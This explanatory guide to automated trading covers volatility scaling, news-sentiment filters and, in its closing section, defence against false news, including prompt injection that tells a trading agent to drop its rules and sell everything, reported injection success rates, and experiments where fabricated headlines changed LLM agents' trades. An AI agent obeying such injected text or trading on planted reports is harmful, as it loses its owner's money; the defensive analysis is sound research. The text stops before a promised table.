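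Cederburg and colleagues confirmed that most scaled portfolios, 77 out of 103, have a positive alpha. But a positive alpha only means that some mix of the scaled and unscaled versions beats the unscaled one, and nobody knows the best mix until the period is over. When they estimated the mix from past data alone, as a real investor must, it left the investor worse off than the unscaled strategy in 72 of the 103 cases. For the market as a whole, the mix had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.46 for the unscaled portfolio.

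This objection does not apply to the rise in the market's Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 in Moreira and Muir's data, since that comparison needs no mixing. But the gain is smaller in recent data. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026) reports that the same rule, applied to the S&P 500 from 2000 to January 2026, raised the Sharpe ratio by at most about 0.02.

Trading costs further weaken the case for volatility scaling. When Bianco and Bernardi charged 0.5 per cent on every change of position, dividing positions by last month's variance improved the Sharpe ratio in only one of 24 stock portfolios. Their smoothed forecast did best of the seven methods they compared, but it helped in fewer than half of the portfolios.

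The improvement from 0.56 to 0.71 in the stock and bond portfolio is also uncertain. The 95 per cent intervals for the two figures are 0.13 to 1.04 and 0.29 to 1.16. The researchers picked the 11-day window after trying several, which tends to inflate backtest results. For an American investor in the top tax bracket, the figure would have risen only from 0.41 to 0.46, because frequent trading makes taxes due sooner.

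Someone building an automated system should count on steadier risk from volatility scaling and assume no extra return. The example system buys rising stocks, but the momentum results may not apply to it because the momentum strategies also short recent losers, which it never does.

### The first fall hits a full-sized position

A volatility estimate reacts to a shock only after it has happened. If a $100,000 account has a 10 per cent annual volatility target and a 20-day rolling window, and the stock has been moving 1 per cent a day, the weight is 0.63 and the program holds $63,000 of the stock.

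Overnight the stock falls 10 per cent. The account loses $6,300, with or without a stop-loss. The window now contains one 10 per cent move and nineteen 1 per cent moves, so the volatility forecast rises to 2.44 per cent and the weight drops to 0.26. The program then sells about $32,500 of stock at the lower price.

If the stock falls another 10 per cent the next day, the account loses about $2,400 instead of $5,700. Scaling reduces the loss on the second bad day, but it does little when the damage comes all at once, as it often does in a single stock after an earnings report.

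When the shock leaves the window 20 trading days later, the program buys about $35,000 of stock in one morning. EWMA avoids that jump, but it would have taken the same first loss. Harvey and colleagues saw only slight improvements when they estimated the volatility of S&P 500 futures from five-minute prices instead of daily ones.

Only a limit set before the shock, such as the example system's 10 per cent cap, reduces the first loss.

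### Calm markets build large positions

The formula divides by volatility, so it produces the largest positions in the quietest markets. In Moreira and Muir's portfolio the typical weight was just under 1, but in 1% of months it was above 6.39, which means investing more than six times the investor's money. For some of the portfolios that Bianco and Bernardi tested, the same rule produced weights of 20 to 60. Moreira and Muir's strategy took its largest losses in calm periods such as the 1960s, when it had more exposure than the market, rather than in the crashes.

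This can happen with an ordinary target after a calm year. In 2017 the volatility of the S&P 500 was below 7 per cent, so a 10 per cent target called for a weight of about 1.5. At that weight, the index's one-day fall of 4.1 per cent on 5 February 2018 would have cost the account 6.2 per cent.

Large positions in calm markets also raise the cost of a wrong prediction. According to *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026), extreme exposures come mainly from the scaling itself and magnify the effect of a model's signal when volatility is low. If a classifier is wrong equally often in calm and turbulent markets, the most money is therefore at stake in its calm-market mistakes.

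Limiting the position does little to reduce risk-adjusted returns. When Moreira and Muir capped the weight at 1, which rules out borrowing, the Sharpe ratio stayed at 0.52. Alpha fell from 4.86 to 2.12 per cent because the average position was smaller.

### Whipsaws and trading costs

A whipsaw happens when a program sells after a fall and buys back after the rebound. April 2025 is a clear example. The S&P 500 fell sharply after the United States announced new tariffs on 2 April and jumped on 9 April when the government paused most of them. The table compares a program that uses EWMA with λ at 0.94 and a 10 per cent annual volatility target with an account that keeps a fixed weight of 0.63. The program starts with a volatility forecast of 1 per cent a day and resets its weight at each close. The comparison excludes trading costs.

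| Day | S&P 500 | Scaled weight | Scaled account since 2 April | Fixed account since 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | −4.8% | 0.63 | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| 4 April | −6.0% | 0.41 | −5.4% | −6.7% |
| 7 April | −0.2% | 0.30 | −5.5% | −6.8% |
| 8 April | −1.6% | 0.31 | −6.0% | −7.8% |
| 9 April | +9.5% | 0.32 | −3.1% | −2.2% |

At the worst point, the scaled account was 1.8 percentage points ahead of the unscaled one. A day later it was 0.9 points behind. The rule then cut the weight again, to 0.21, because it squares each return and so treats a large rise the same as a large fall.

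The program traded about 45 per cent of the account's value over the five days. At 0.1 per cent of the amount traded, fees came to less than 0.05 per cent of the account, so missing the rebound cost about twenty times as much as the fees.

Fees matter more when the rule trades like this every month. Moreira and Muir's weight changed by 0.73 of the account in an average month, and a cost of 0.56 per cent on each change would have wiped out the alpha. With the weight capped at 1, the average change fell to 0.16 and the break-even cost rose to 1.10 per cent. In the portfolios Bianco and Bernardi tested, the average monthly change was between 1.0 and 1.9 with last month's variance, and mostly below 0.2 with their smoothed forecast.

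How well selling early in a crisis works depends on how long the crisis lasts. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* points out that a rule based on last month's variance cuts exposure early in an episode, while volatility is still rising and returns tend to be negative. This worked in 2008 because stocks kept falling for months. Moreira and Muir's strategy was almost entirely in cash that autumn and returned to stocks as the turbulence faded. In April 2025 stocks rebounded within a week, before any volatility estimate could have returned to calm levels.

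### Many funds selling at once

If many funds scale by volatility, a sharp fall leads them all to sell at the same time. Their selling can push prices down further, which raises measured volatility and leads the funds to sell more.

Many market participants suspected this in February 2018. After an unusually calm 2017, the S&P 500 fell 2.1 per cent on Friday 2 February and 4.1 per cent the following Monday, when the VIX, a measure of the volatility that option prices imply for the next month, rose from about 17 to 37. Some of that Monday's trading was certainly forced, because funds and notes that bet on falling volatility had to buy volatility futures as their prices rose. One of the largest, a Credit Suisse note known as XIV, lost more than 90 per cent of its value. But these products were not volatility-targeting funds, which hold stocks and sell them when volatility rises.

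No public record lists the daily trades of volatility-targeting funds, so any figure for their selling comes from a model, and the modeller has to guess the rules the funds follow. Suppose such funds manage $100 billion, with a 10 per cent target and a forecast of 1 per cent a day. After a 4.1 per cent fall, they would sell:

- about $16 billion if they use EWMA with λ at 0.94
- about $15 billion with a 20-day window
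- about $6 billion with a 60-day window

A maximum daily change of 0.10 would limit the first day's selling to less than $10 billion. An exposure cap can also delay sales. If the forecast is 0.3 per cent a day and the cap is 1.5, the formula gives a weight of 2.1, so volatility can rise by 40 per cent before a fund has to sell. The total managed by such funds is also an estimate, which adds further uncertainty.

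Timing also makes it harder to blame these funds for the fall on Monday 5 February. Those that follow index rules like the ones S&P publishes use volatility measured days earlier, so much of their selling would come later in the week. The index fell another 3.8 per cent that Thursday, which is consistent with delayed selling but does not prove it.

Forced trading is easier to measure for leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of an asset's daily return. A fund with $100 million that promises twice a stock's daily return holds $200 million of exposure. If the stock falls 5 per cent, the fund has $90 million left and $190 million of exposure. It must then sell $10 million near the close to get back to twice its assets, and other traders can work out the order in advance.

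*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) measures the danger by the loop gain, which is the effect of an order on the closing price multiplied by the total capital that has to rebalance. In the simplest case, where each round of selling triggers another in the same proportion, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − loop gain). For the largest groups of leveraged funds on single US stocks, the loop gain was between 0.06 and 0.22, which would turn a 1 per cent fall into one of 1.06 to 1.28 per cent. For SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, it averaged 0.51 after the launch of a leveraged fund on its stock, which would double the fall.

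That arithmetic leaves out other traders. When the loop gain is near zero, traders who foresee the funds' orders take the other side and steady the price, but as the loop gain rises, their trading makes the move larger. The same paper argues that volatility targeting gives these traders a similar opportunity, but its measurements cover only leveraged funds, so the Korean figure is not an estimate for volatility-targeting funds.

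A small account can't move the market, but its sell orders go out on the same days as everyone else's, when prices are worst. After a large move, a program can at least avoid selling in the last minutes before the close, when leveraged funds place their orders.

### Signs in a log that scaling is not working

The most direct check is to compare the account's realised volatility with the target, allowing for chance. If an account is on its 10 per cent target and returns are normally distributed, volatility measured over 60 daily returns will fall between about 8.2 and 11.8 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. The range is somewhat wider for real returns. A reading of 15 per cent is a reason to investigate. Realised volatility can drift far from the target in a single year when a program adjusts only once a month. Devanathan and colleagues found a range of 4 to 12 per cent for a 7 per cent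 target.

Realised volatility well below target often means a cap is binding or the program is holding cash, and neither is a fault. Volatility well above target usually comes from poor forecasts or from rising correlation between holdings.

A trader can find out why an account is too volatile by dividing each position's daily return by the volatility that the program forecast for it the evening before. The results should have a standard deviation near 1. If it is 1.5, the program is underestimating volatility by a third and its positions are 50 per cent too large. If it is near 1 for each stock and the account is still too volatile, the holdings are moving together.

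A plot of logged position sizes against volatility can also show whether scaling is happening at all. In the example system, the cap sets nearly every purchase, so the line would be flat instead of sloping down.

The log should include the weight that the program held on each of the account's ten worst days. Some of those days will be first shocks that hit while the position was at full size, which no estimator could have avoided. If the weight was at or near the cap after a quiet spell on most of them, the cap is too high. Whipsaws can be found by comparing the price at each volatility-driven sale with the price at which the program bought back. Repeated buying at higher prices suggests that the estimator is too jumpy or the rebalancing band too narrow.

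Finally, the builder can replay the whole log with the weight fixed at its average. When Devanathan and colleagues did this for a more elaborate portfolio that also used return forecasts, keeping the mix constant lowered its Sharpe ratio from 1.08 to 0.73. If the scaled account has neither steadier volatility nor a smaller drawdown than the replay, the scaling adds trading costs without any benefit.

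## Building a news-sentiment filter

Volatility scaling responds only after the price moves, and news sometimes reaches a program before then. Many builders therefore add a sentiment filter, a rule that blocks or closes trades when a model scores recent news as bad enough. Pillai and colleagues use Tesla as an example. A program that reads only prices would buy the stock if its moving averages and MACD all favoured a purchase, even on the day that news broke of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

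A news-sentiment filter collects news, matches each item to a stock, scores its sentiment, combines the scores into one number per stock, compares that number with a threshold and acts on a breach. In the example system, the last three steps are the weakest, and none of them uses machine learning.

### Collecting news and matching it to a stock

Companies often publish important news when the market is closed. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that 39 per cent of headlines reporting new earnings and 38 per cent of those on guidance (a company's forecast of its own results) came out after the close. A filter that runs before the open therefore needs all the news published since its last run, including the previous afternoon and, on Mondays, the weekend. The method in *A Sentiment Analysis Approach to the Prediction of Market Volatility* (2020) carries weekend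 scores over to the next trading day.

The example system's news window closes at 9:30 a.m., but Pillai and colleagues do not specify when it opens. If the program requests articles by calendar date, it will never score an article published at 4:05 p.m. on Tuesday about a company's poor earnings. The article is too late for Tuesday's cut-off, and Wednesday's run requests only Wednesday's articles.

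News feeds also lag behind companies' official filings. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,709 news items about earnings with the filings and found that 72 per cent appeared after the filing, by a median of 32 minutes.

Filters usually match articles to companies using the ticker symbols that the feed attaches to each article. A story about a supplier losing a contract may carry the ticker of the rival that won it. FinBERT gives the text a single rating, so the rival would receive a negative score for good news. Feng and colleagues ignored items that tagged more than three companies, then used a language model to check that each remaining item concerned the company and reported something new. After these checks and another for suspicious instructions in the text, 43 per cent of about 74,000 item-company pairs remained. Pillai and colleagues describe no such check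 and do not mention removing duplicates, so a wire story that ten websites reprint would count ten times.

### Scoring each item

FinBERT gives each article three probabilities, for positive, neutral and negative, which add up to 1. The example system subtracts the negative probability from the positive one, so an article with probabilities of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96 scores −0.95.

This number reflects how sure the model is that the text is negative, not how bad the news is. A small dip in quarterly profit and a bankruptcy filing can both score −0.95. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) similarly argues that a single tone score throws away most of the information in a news item.

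Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, measured FinBERT's accuracy at 97.2 per cent on Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences labelled by people with financial expertise. But FinBERT's developer had trained it on the same collection, and the test used only the 2,264 sentences on which every annotator agreed. Accuracy is 86 per cent with the disputed sentences included, according to *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026).

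General language models now do about as well as FinBERT without special training. In Bisharat and Hean's test, Qwen 2.5, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, scored 92.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, the only commercial model they tried, scored 93.6 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second version of FinBERT, not trained on the collection, scored 91.7 per cent. Small language models also beat FinBERT in *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), in some cases with no task-specific training.

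Bisharat and Hean also scored 221 earnings announcements by 15 large US companies. The models were best at recognising very good and very poor results, which suits a filter, since it only has to catch the worst news. However, no model's scores were significantly related to the stock's return the next day.

A harder test is whether FinBERT follows the meaning of a sentence or just its familiar wording. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, took 317 sentences that named a company and gave a figure, and had a language model replace only the key financial term with its opposite. FinBERT kept its original label in 288 sentences, or 91 per cent. For example, it gave a negative label to a headline about earnings dropping 16 per cent, and kept that label when "losses" replaced "earnings", although a drop in losses is good news.

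Cioboata and Bildea count every unchanged label as an error, which probably overstates the problem. Their list of opposites pairs profit with loss, which reverses the meaning, but it also pairs revenue with cost. That swap turns "revenue rose 10 per cent" into "cost rose 10 per cent", which is much weaker bad news than "revenue fell 10 per cent" because a growing company usually spends more. A careful reader might call it neutral. A sentence can also contain other good or bad news that the swap leaves in place. The researchers report no human check of which sentences changed meaning, so the true error rate is unknown.

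The test also counted labels, while the filter uses probabilities. An article's score could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without the label changing.

Still, FinBERT kept its label on 191 of 213 positive sentences after the swap, and a filter would miss the bad news where the swap had turned good news into bad. It also kept its label on 94 of 100 negative sentences, and a filter would raise a false alarm where the swap had turned bad news into good. A builder can check for this in an hour by scoring a few dozen headlines such as "losses narrow" and "costs fall".

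### Combining the scores

The example system's daily score for a stock is the plain average over its N articles:

daily score = (1 / N) × sum of (positive probability − negative probability)

Neutral articles pull this average towards zero. If a company has four routine articles scoring 0 and one about a newly public fraud investigation scoring −0.95, its daily score is −0.95 / 5, or −0.19. The filter trips at −0.70, so it allows trading to continue during the kind of event it is meant to catch.

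| Articles at −0.95 | Neutral articles | Daily score | Filter trips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.95 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | −0.48 | No |
| 1 | 4 | −0.19 | No |
| 7 | 3 | −0.67 | No |
| 8 | 2 | −0.76 | Yes |

When the other articles are neutral, about three quarters of the articles must be strongly negative before the filter trips. It is therefore less sensitive for famous companies, which have routine stories every day, than for companies that get little coverage. A company's own statement can also offset negative coverage. FinBERT's average score for the earnings releases that Bisharat and Hean collected was +0.65, and averaging one release at that score with one article at −0.95 gives −0.15.

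Wang and Ma (2024), in *MANA-Net*, measured the same effect on 2.7 million news items. The standard deviation of FinBERT's negative probability was 0.182 across single items but only 0.028 across daily averages, which made days hard to tell apart. They averaged up to 1,953 items a day across the whole market, and averaging the news for a single stock would remove less of the variation.

A real disaster attracts a lot of coverage, and after a day or two negative articles may outnumber the rest, but by then the price has usually fallen.

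Instead of a simple average, the filter can use the worst item, weight recent items more heavily, or have a model sort items into event categories and block trades only for categories on a list, such as fraud, bankruptcy or a cut in guidance. The next table applies each rule at 9 a.m., with a threshold of −0.70 where the rule needs one. The recency rule halves an item's weight every six hours, and the event rule assumes the model picks the right category.

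| Morning's news | Plain average | Worst item | Recency-weighted average | Event category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigation at 8 a.m., four neutral items from the previous morning | Miss (−0.19) | Blocks | Blocks (−0.74) | Blocks |
| Fraud investigation and four neutral items, all at 8 a.m. | Miss (−0.19) | Blocks | Miss (−0.19) | Blocks |
| "Losses fell 16%" misread as −0.95, four neutral items, all at 8 a.m. | Correctly open | False alarm | Correctly open | Correctly open |
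| Five items at −0.80 saying the shares fell with their sector | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Correctly open |
| Five items at −0.95 about a factory fire, which is not on the list | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Miss |

The worst-item rule misses the least, but it raises more false alarms for stocks with more news coverage. If the model badly misreads 2 per cent of harmless items, a stock with five such items in a day has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that day, and one with twenty has a 33 per cent chance. A single fabricated story can also trigger a false alarm.

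Event categories do well in the table because the table assumes perfect classification. Feng and colleagues compared their model's categories with those in companies' SEC filings. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 for earnings, 0.61 for deals and 0.56 for management changes, although the legal categories in the filings are too coarse for an exact comparison.

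Other averages help less. *Do News and Social Media Tell the Same Story?* (2026) describes Bloomberg's daily company score, which weights each story by the classifier's confidence. If the fraud story scores −1 with a confidence of 0.95 and the four neutral stories have a confidence of 0.6 each, the daily score is only −0.28. *A Framework for the Construction of a Sentiment-Driven Performance Index* (2024) uses a score that shrinks when fewer sources than usual write about a company, which reduces false alarms but also weakens the signal from the first report of a scandal.

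Summing scores instead of averaging them keeps neutral items from diluting the signal, because they add nothing to the sum. Feng and colleagues sum scores for their news signal, but they group reports of the same event and count ten copies of a story about 1.6 times as much as one. They also cap each event's score and the total to prevent a flood of articles from dominating.

A separate alarm tracks the highest probability that any relevant item reports a serious problem. This combines the worst-item rule with event categories and is the best starting point for a small system, as long as the program first removes duplicates and irrelevant articles.

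### Choosing the threshold

Pillai and colleagues do not explain why they chose −0.70 or report results for any other value. A builder can choose a threshold by working out how often an alert must be right for trading on it to break even.

Suppose the program holds $10,000 of a stock. If an alert is right, the stock falls another 5 per cent and selling saves $500. If it is wrong, the stock rises 1 per cent and selling forgoes $100. Selling and buying back costs $20 either way. With p as the share of alerts that are right, the filter pays when

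500p − 100(1 − p) − 20 > 0

which means p must be above 20 per cent. The further 5 per cent has to start from the price at which the program can actually sell. Any fall before that is already lost.

Serious events are rare, so even a fairly accurate filter can fail this test. A program that follows 100 stocks makes about 25,200 daily checks a year. If there are 50 serious events and the filter catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other checks, it produces about 250 false alarms. Only one alert in six is correct, and the filter loses money. A filter that only blocks purchases doesn't pay the $20, and with the same accuracy it roughly breaks even.

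The threshold also has to change with the model. FinBERT's scores averaged 0.65 across 221 earnings releases, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Scores from Gemma 3, a small open model, averaged 0.79 on the same releases, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A score of −0.70 is therefore 2.6 standard deviations below FinBERT's average and 5.8 below Gemma's. If a builder swaps the model and keeps the threshold, the filter may stop triggering without the builder noticing.

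### What a breach does

Pillai and colleagues write that the filter prevents purchases, but none of the entry conditions in their published algorithm uses the news score, which appears only in the exit step.

If the program follows the algorithm as printed, it can buy a stock on the morning its news score is −0.90. At the next day's run it holds the stock, so it reaches the exit step and sells if the score is still below −0.70. In that case the filter has caused a loss-making round trip. One extra condition in the entry step would fix this. The paper does not make clear which version produced the backtest results.

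The filter has a second gap after a news-driven sale. The daily score resets each morning, so a day of neutral articles brings it back to about zero. If the 20-day average return is still positive, the program can buy the stock back two days after a fraud report. A waiting period of, say, ten trading days would prevent this.

The third weakness is timing. A daily run cannot respond to a story published at 10 a.m. until the next morning, and the position is unprotected in between unless it has a stop-loss.

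A filter can respond to a breach by selling only part of a holding, which limits the cost of a false alarm. Feng and colleagues' program halves a holding when the probability of a serious problem reaches 0.8. It removes the stock only if two different writers report the problem and there is also a sign that doesn't depend on the news, either a severe SEC filing or an unusual fall in the price.

### When there is no score

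Pillai and colleagues do not specify what happens on a day without news. The formula divides by the number of articles, so on such a day it would divide by zero.

The result depends on small details of the code. Plain Python stops with an error, and the program may then make no trades at all, including sales of other stocks. NumPy, Python's common numerical library, instead returns "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. Two rules that look equivalent can then give opposite results. A rule that blocks purchases if the score is below −0.70 would let the purchase through, while a rule that allows purchases only if the score is at least −0.70 would block it.

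When a filter has no score, it can let trades go ahead (failing open) or block them (failing closed). Blocking a purchase does little harm, since the account only misses a trade. But a filter that treated a missing score as bad news would sell all existing holdings whenever the news feed broke. A sensible filter therefore blocks purchases and leaves holdings alone when the score is missing.

The program has to distinguish a day without news from a broken feed. If the feed is working and a company has no articles, its score can be zero, as in the 2024 performance index. If 100 large companies all have no articles, the feed is almost certainly down. Partial failures are harder to spot. For example, a request limit could leave the program with news for the first 25 stocks on its list and none for the other 75. Logging the number of articles per stock and comparing it with the usual number catches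 both kinds of failure.

### Whether filters reduce losses

The example system's results cannot be used to isolate the effect of the news filter, because its benchmark also lacks the classifier, the regime filter and the sizing rule. Few studies test a coded filter directly, and the closest evidence comes from experiments that remove news from the inputs of language-model agents.

Wang ran the most thorough of these tests. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded 56 large US stocks through the 2020 crash and rebound, the 2022 bear market and the 2026 rally. Wang paired each run with an otherwise identical one in which the agent got either no headlines or headlines about another company. The table gives the average change over 18 pairs in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

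| Change from normal headlines | No headlines | Another company's headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) |
| Worst five-day loss | +0.8 (+0.2 to +1.5) | +0.6 (−0.4 to +1.4) |
| Largest drawdown | +1.1 (−0.4 to +2.8) | +1.8 (−0.2 to +3.7) |

Agents without headlines lost slightly more in their worst week. Wang concludes that the content of the headlines made no difference, because agents with the wrong headlines did not do measurably worse. But the estimates for the two experiments are similar, and 18 pairs are too few to rule out a small benefit. During the crash, from 19 February to 23 March 2020, agents with headlines lost 16.6 per cent and those without lost 15.9 per cent.

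Wang also found that stocks the agents held when bad news came out beat the S&P 500 fund by an average of 1.09 per cent over the next 20 trading days. Wang therefore advises builders not to add a rule that sells on bad news. This advice is too strong for a filter aimed at disasters, because the 56 stocks are among today's largest companies and so exclude any company that collapsed after a scandal. The average also mixes minor disappointments with serious events.

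Selling on ordinary bad news does little because the price has already moved. After bad earnings news, the average stock fell a further 0.08 per cent relative to the market between the next open and the close, which is indistinguishable from zero. Feng and colleagues found the same for FinBERT, whose scores had a correlation of 0.094 with the market's reaction to the event but 0.004 with returns from the first trade after the article appeared.

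In another of Wang's experiments, the closest test of an entry filter, the prompt allowed GPT-5.6 Luna to buy only when both the trend and the news were positive. The largest drawdown shrank by 7.7 percentage points, but the share of the agent's money in stocks also fell by 26 points. An instruction to keep 30 per cent in cash cut the drawdown by 12.7 points and the share in stocks by 37. The filter reduced risk mainly by keeping the agent out of the market, which the cash rule did at least as well. These figures come from only six pairs of runs on nine stocks and index funds.

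Other studies are mixed:

- In *LiveOption* (2026), taking news away from agents that traded options raised the average largest drawdown from 7 to 8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.
- Singhi (2025), in *An Adaptive Multi-Agent Bitcoin Trading System*, tested an agent that traded on news and social media mood. In falling markets it lost 17.7 per cent, against 14 per cent for a fixed portfolio of half bitcoin and half cash. It did better than that portfolio over the full ten months.
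- *Portfolio Optimization under Dynamic Rebalancing via Topological Data Analysis and News Sentiments* (2026) reports that adding sentiment to technical indicators generally improved returns and risk-adjusted measures. Sentiment was one ingredient in building the portfolio there, so the result says little about a rule that blocks trades.

For a program that trades large US stocks once a day, the evidence supports using a filter to block purchases after serious news, but gives little reason to sell on tone alone. The example system particularly needs this block because its points score rewards a low RSI, which is common after bad news drives a stock down. Filters may do more for small companies, where prices absorb news more slowly, but Wang's tests did not cover them. A builder can collect evidence by logging every purchase that the filter blocks and what the stock did over the following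 20 trading days.

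## Guarding against false and manipulated news

A news-sentiment filter does not check whether an article is true. Even a perfect classifier would rate a fabricated report of fraud as strongly negative, because the text is strongly negative. FinBERT misreads articles by accident, but someone who publishes a false report can choose which stock the program sells and when.

### Hoaxes that moved prices

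On 25 August 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a Californian technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. According to the SEC (2000), Mark Jakob had sold 3,000 borrowed Emulex shares at about $80 and was losing money because the price had risen above $113. Posing as Emulex, he emailed a press release to his former employer, Internet Wire, which distributed it at 9:30 a.m. In it he claimed that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, that the chief executive had resigned and that Emulex would restate a profit as a loss.

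At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on the release, and Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after the company told the exchange that the release was false. The stock closed at $105.75. Jakob made over $241,000 and later received a 44-month prison sentence, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

On 23 April 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's account reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The US Department of Justice attributes the takeover of the account to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group. SecurityWeek reported that the S&P 500 lost 0.8 per cent and recovered within three or four minutes. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly erased $136.5 billion.

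People probably sold first. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) quotes a market researcher who found that the fastest trading firms took 15 seconds to react, although their programs normally need milliseconds. The programs then followed the falling price. A program that uses no news can therefore still lose money to a hoax, and so can a trader who uses a stop-loss. In the Emulex case, any stop between $43 and $103 would have triggered a sale during the fall.

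The third case shows how a rumour gains credibility when respectable sources repeat it. On 7 April 2025, an account on X with about 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs for every country except China. An account with 850,000 followers repeated it, CNBC put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC. Stocks swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, according to Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). The White House denied the report.

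### False reports and hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in text that a language model will process. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for a trading agent to drop its rules and sell everything. The attack works when the model mistakes the outside text for an order from its owner. A false report contains no instruction, so the agent follows its owner's rules correctly but trades on a false claim.

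Genuine news doesn't need to contain instructions for the software that reads it, so a defender can search for such instructions. Feng and colleagues' check for suspicious instructions does this, but a well-written false report would pass it.

The example system is exposed mainly to false reports, because FinBERT only produces three probabilities and can't follow an instruction. A trading agent is exposed to both false reports and prompt injection, and prompt injection is more dangerous when the agent can use tools. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, September 2026) collects published success rates for prompt injection against general-purpose agents. In one set of tests, the success rate was 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 27 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 30 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks adapted to get past defences worked in 63 per cent of cases against GPT-5.4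 and 93 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro.

Wang and Saxena also audited the released code of seven trading agents. Two of them run model-written code on the owner's computer without isolating it from the rest of the machine. An instruction hidden in a news story could therefore end up running there as a program.

An attacker may not need a false claim or an instruction to mislead a trading model. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three older stock-prediction models by adding a copy of a genuine tweet with one word changed. This flipped 12 to 20 per cent of predictions that had been correct, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the change was random.

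### Why the text cannot settle the question

On 9 April 2025, two days after the false tariff headline, the US government announced a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs but excluded China from it. The false headline had almost the same wording, so a filter that uses only the text has to treat the two alike.

Wang and Saxena's October follow-up, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), makes this argument in general terms. When fabricated reports look like genuine ones, a content filter can catch more of them only by blocking about as many more true reports, though it can still catch clumsy fakes.

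The evidence comes from editing five of the more successful fabricated reports, three of which had changed the agent's trade every time. Removing either the attribution to a source or the urgent wording from one of those three stopped it from working, although the claim was the same. Marking reports as unconfirmed cut their success by 60 to 80 per cent. Each report was tested on one stock with five runs per wording, so the figures are rough. Real breaking news also names its sources and sounds urgent, so a filter that blocked those features would block news the owner wants.

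### How often fabricated news changes a trade

For the main experiment in October, Wang and Saxena built a simple agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to follow trends. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent received prices, technical indicators, its current position and some news, and returned buy, sell or hold with a number of shares. They recorded its decision on the ordinary news, then added one piece of text and ran it again ten times. An attack counted as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. When they added nothing, the decision stayed the same in all 150 repeat runs.

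The initial experiments included 3,750 runs with 25 fabricated news items and 3,000 runs with 20 payloads designed to override the agent's instructions. Follow-up experiments brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false event | 79% |
| Invented panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 62% |
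| Selective evidence | 53% |
| Vague claim about sentiment | 51% |
| **All fabricated information** | **62%** |
| **Attempts to override instructions** | **14%** |

The 14 per cent includes attempts to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have. Without them the figure is about 16 per cent.

The experiment had no matching set of true reports, so the 62 per cent partly measures how readily the agent responds to any important news, which it is meant to do. A changed decision also does not necessarily lose money. In a two-month simulation with a $10,000 account that could borrow another $10,000, a single fabricated item raised the final balance by $30 to $125 on average. Repeated false good news raised the largest drawdown by an average of 7.9 percentage points, although the account made money because most of the stocks were rising. The attacker controlled how much risk the account took, but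 whether that risk led to a profit or a loss depended on how the market moved.

The main test probably understates the problem because the researchers put each fabricated item under a label that marked it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a false item carried the label, but did so in 46 per cent of runs when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. Across four models, unlabelled items changed 46 to 72 per cent of decisions, though the items were the 12 texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

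Larger models helped only partly. On the five strongest attacks, the rate was 65 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 44 per cent for GPT-4o and 45 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 did not react to a false report of a chief executive's arrest for the two stocks in which it had planned no trade, but often did for the other three. None of the six models in the study is among the strongest available in late 2026.

Even with 240 routine headlines for each false one, the agent still changed every decision on the three stocks tested. The example system would do better because its averaging hides a lone false story among neutral articles, just as it hides a lone true one. But the program doesn't remove duplicates. If 12 websites carried the false story, each scored −0.95, alongside four neutral articles, the average would reach −0.71, just past the threshold, and the program would sell.

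### Headlines and old hoaxes on three newer models

In September, Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on a simpler decision. Each model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the recent price change from −6 to +6 per cent and whether the position was new or down 3 per cent. Half the cases included one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting.

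With that headline, Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek and Gemini sometimes sold after a fall, so a few of their sales might have happened anyway. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline was about a cut in guidance or the chief executive's resignation, and when the prompt included summaries from analysts and a risk manager's warning to protect capital.

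The researchers then replayed four real hoaxes. The table shows how often each model sold.

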